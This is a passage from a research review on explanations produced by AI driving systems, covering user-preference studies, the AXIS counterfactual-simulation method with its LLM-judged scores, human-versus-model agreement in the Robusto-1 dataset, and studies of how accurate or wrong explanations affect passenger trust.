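|---|---|---|---|
| More useful for a safe decision | 74.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Describes the scene more precisely | 76.8% | 18.8% | 4.4% |
| Would trust this AI more in their own car | 82.0% | 12.9% | 5.1% |

With 25 people and 30 scenes, there were 750 choices per criterion, but these choices aren't independent because each person's taste affects 30 of them. Still, the preference is large, so it is reasonable to conclude that young drivers prefer UniDrive's explanations to those of a model from 2023. The study doesn't establish how good either model is, because a driver who finds both explanations poor can still prefer one.

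The drivers chose UniDrive 5.2 percentage points more often for trust than for accuracy, so in at least 39 of the 750 cases a driver trusted UniDrive more without judging its description more accurate. Something else, perhaps tone or detail, must have influenced those choices.

Even a unanimous preference for UniDrive's explanations would not show that they were faithful. The drivers were given only the scene and two texts, so their choices could not reflect how either model produced its text. Testing faithfulness would have required an intervention, such as removing the cited hazard from the video.

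One of UniDrive's errors shows how a preferred explanation can mislead. In the clip, a pedestrian was walking in the car's lane and the correct advice was to brake. UniDrive described a vehicle parked on the right and advised moving slightly and passing. A passenger who hadn't noticed the pedestrian would find nothing odd about this advice. Gao and colleagues think the model is biased towards large, close objects.

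Expert review has its own weaknesses. The comparison of Alpamayo's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning, for example, depended on a single annotator.

### A language model that questions a simulator

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, AAMAS 2026; first released in 2025) introduces AXIS, a method that tries to base explanations on experiments instead of on what sounds likely. A language model receives a written account of what each vehicle did, so it doesn't have to interpret video. It can then tell a driving simulator to remove a vehicle, add one, make one behave differently, or look up what one was doing at a given moment. The simulator runs the altered scene and returns the result as text. The model can repeat this for up to ten rounds before it writes its final explanation.

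In one scene, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right, and vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. When asked why, GPT-4.1 without the simulator wrote that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space. With AXIS, a model can remove vehicle 1 in the simulator, and vehicle 0 then stays in its lane. The model can also make vehicle 0 stay behind vehicle 1, which slows vehicle 0 down. After such tests, GPT-4.1 correctly wrote that vehicle 0 had changed lanes to avoid a conflict with vehicle 1 and keep its speed.

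The researchers used ten scenes with up to five vehicles. Five scenes showed ordinary driving, two included a vehicle behaving irrationally, and three included hidden vehicles. They tested five language models, with up to three questions about each scene. Another model, Claude 3.5, did all the scoring. It rated preference from 1 to 5, based on how complete, satisfying, detailed and trustworthy an explanation seemed. It also rated correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing the explanation with the researchers' own. In the 2025 version, Gyevnár and colleagues describe measuring usefulness by giving Claude 3.5 an explanation and having it choose the vehicle's goal and next action from four options each.

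The table shows the scores without AXIS and then with it. The last two columns give the percentage of correct predictions.

| | Preference | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59 → 73 | 59 → 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50 → 73 | 59 → 45 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45 → 64 | 27 → 64 |
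| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55 → 68 | 59 → 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50 → 50 | 59 → 50 |

Correctness rose for all five models, but preference fell for three. The judge often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which Gyevnár and colleagues suspect people would consider superfluous. With AXIS, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the most correct explanations, but GPT-4.1's were more useful for predicting both the goal and the next action. The researchers suggest that the longer explanations confused the judge by mentioning too many causes.

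Without any explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions. Ordinary explanations from four of the five models made it slightly worse at predicting goals, and Llama's roughly halved its accuracy on next actions. But the percentages are consistent with a total of only 22 questions, in which case GPT-4.1's improvement from 59% to 73% would be three more correct answers.

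The gains in correctness may also be partly an effect of selection. AXIS produces an explanation in every round, and the researchers reported the one with the best combined score for preference and correctness. The models without AXIS had only one attempt. Suppose five explanations are equally good but the judge's scores vary randomly, with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest score would be about 0.6 points above the average, about as large as the biggest gain in the table. Selection can't explain the improvements in prediction in the same way, because the researchers did not use prediction scores to choose explanations.

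AXIS still has an advantage over asking a model to justify a manoeuvre from memory. It can remove a vehicle and run the planner again, which directly tests the system whose behaviour needs explaining. If the simulator reproduces the car's driving software well, the result is evidence about what made the car act. The final explanation is less reliable because the language model chooses which experiments to run and how to summarise them. In scenes with irrational drivers, the models mostly ignored the irrational behaviour and never tested it. In scenes with hidden vehicles, they either missed the hidden cause or assumed that every other vehicle was hidden.

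### How far people agree with each other

The correctness score in AXIS depends on the researchers' own explanation of each scene, and most benchmarks use one or two human answers as the standard. This works only if other people would have given similar answers. *Robusto-1 Dataset* (Cusipuma, Ortega and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking nine people from Peru and six models the same 15 questions about each of seven five-second dashcam clips from Peru. Five questions were about what was in the clip, five were multiple-choice, and five were counterfactual or hypothetical, such as what would have had to happen for the driver to crash.

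The researchers turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. For each person and model, they worked out which answers resembled each other, then compared these patterns. People's patterns were very similar on the multiple-choice questions, less so on questions about the clip, and hardly similar on the counterfactual questions. The models' patterns were similar on all three kinds of question.

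Some of this is due to the format, because people have less room to differ when they choose from a list. The counterfactual questions also have many good answers. One person may write that the driver would have crashed if the bus had braked, and another that the driver would have crashed if a dog had run out. Both can be right, but a benchmark that uses the first answer as its reference could mark the second as wrong. About half the participants said that many of the questions seemed subjective.

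The models' similar answers don't show that they understood the clips. The supplement to *Robusto-1 Dataset* reports that one of the six, DeepSeek V3, could only read text in the images. It therefore couldn't see the road, yet its answers resembled those of models that could. In a preliminary test with a moving ball, it had relied on hints in the file names and failed once the researchers changed them.

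The follow-up by Cespedes and colleagues compared answers from ten people from Lima, ten from New York and ten models on 20 clips on which models had disagreed most. People again disagreed on counterfactual questions, so strongly that their answer patterns were closer to the models' than to each other's. On reasoning questions, such as whether it was safe for pedestrians to cross, people matched each other better than the models matched them. Human disagreement is therefore a bigger problem when judging answers about what might have happened than answers about the present scene.

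### Passengers' trust

Developers often justify explanations as a way to increase trust, but higher trust is only desirable if the car deserves it. Trust tracks reliability if people rely on a car more when it drives well and less when it drives badly. A simple measure is

discrimination = P(rely | car is right) − P(rely | car is wrong)

A study that reports only higher trust can't establish that explanations made anyone safer, because passengers may also be trusting the car more when it drives badly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that passengers without explanations rely on a car in 60% of the situations it handles well and 40% of those it handles badly. If explanations raise these figures to 80% and 60%, trust rises by 20 points, but passengers accept more bad driving, and discrimination, the gap between the two figures, stays at 20 points. If explanations instead change the figures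 to 70% and 20%, discrimination rises to 50 points, although average trust falls slightly when the two kinds of situation are equally common.

The evidence on trust is mixed. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) notes that explanations from automated vehicles have not always increased trust. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) reports that well-designed explanations did increase it. They also helped drivers assess the car's behaviour accurately, which is more valuable than increasing trust.

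People also care when explanations are given. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested explanations on real roads. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, an experimenter played the part of the automated system, and passengers preferred explanations in risky situations to a continuous commentary. Atakishiyev and colleagues also cite earlier work in which constant explanations overloaded and distracted people who were still responsible for driving. These findings are reasons to explain less often, but a preference for explanations at dangerous moments doesn't show that people can tell when those explanations are wrong.

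In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested wrong explanations on 232 people in the United States, who watched simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds, such as a car slowing for a pedestrian in fog. Each person saw nine scenes in three versions. The explanation was accurate in one, gave the right action but the wrong reason in another, and got both wrong in the third. The driving was identical in all three versions, and the final analysis included only scenes where the car drove correctly and lawfully.

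Errors in the explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car, more inclined to take control, less satisfied with the explanation and less confident in the car's driving ability. Larger errors had stronger effects, as did errors in scenes where people saw more potential for harm. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), which describes an experiment with the same design, reports that comfort and willingness to rely on the car were only low to moderate even when the explanations were accurate.

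It clearly makes sense for people to be less satisfied with a wrong explanation. It is harder to judge whether they should also be less confident in the driving, since the car drove just as well. A false reason is more worrying if it comes from the model that drives than from a separate explainer, so passengers would need to know which kind of system their car uses.

Errors may also have been easier to notice in the experiment than they would be on a real journey. Participants watched the road and saw an accurate version of every scene, whereas a passenger may be looking at her phone. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. They also describe an experiment in which drivers preferred to hear only why the car was acting, but drove more safely when they also heard what it was doing. Designers who rely on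 people's preferences can therefore end up choosing the less safe explanation.

Vague explanations might preserve trust by hiding errors. A passenger who hears "slowing for an obstacle" can't tell from those words whether the car has detected a child or mistaken a shadow for one, but could check "slowing for a child on the left" by looking. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested this in a virtual-reality simulator by comparing vague spoken explanations with ones specific enough to expose the car's mistakes.

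Another option is for the system to state how uncertain it is. *When2Talk* (2026), a study of when in-car assistants should speak, cites evidence that this can help people judge a system's abilities more accurately. But the system must be less certain when it is wrong, and when Mammen and colleagues tested models on driving-theory questions, the models' confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.
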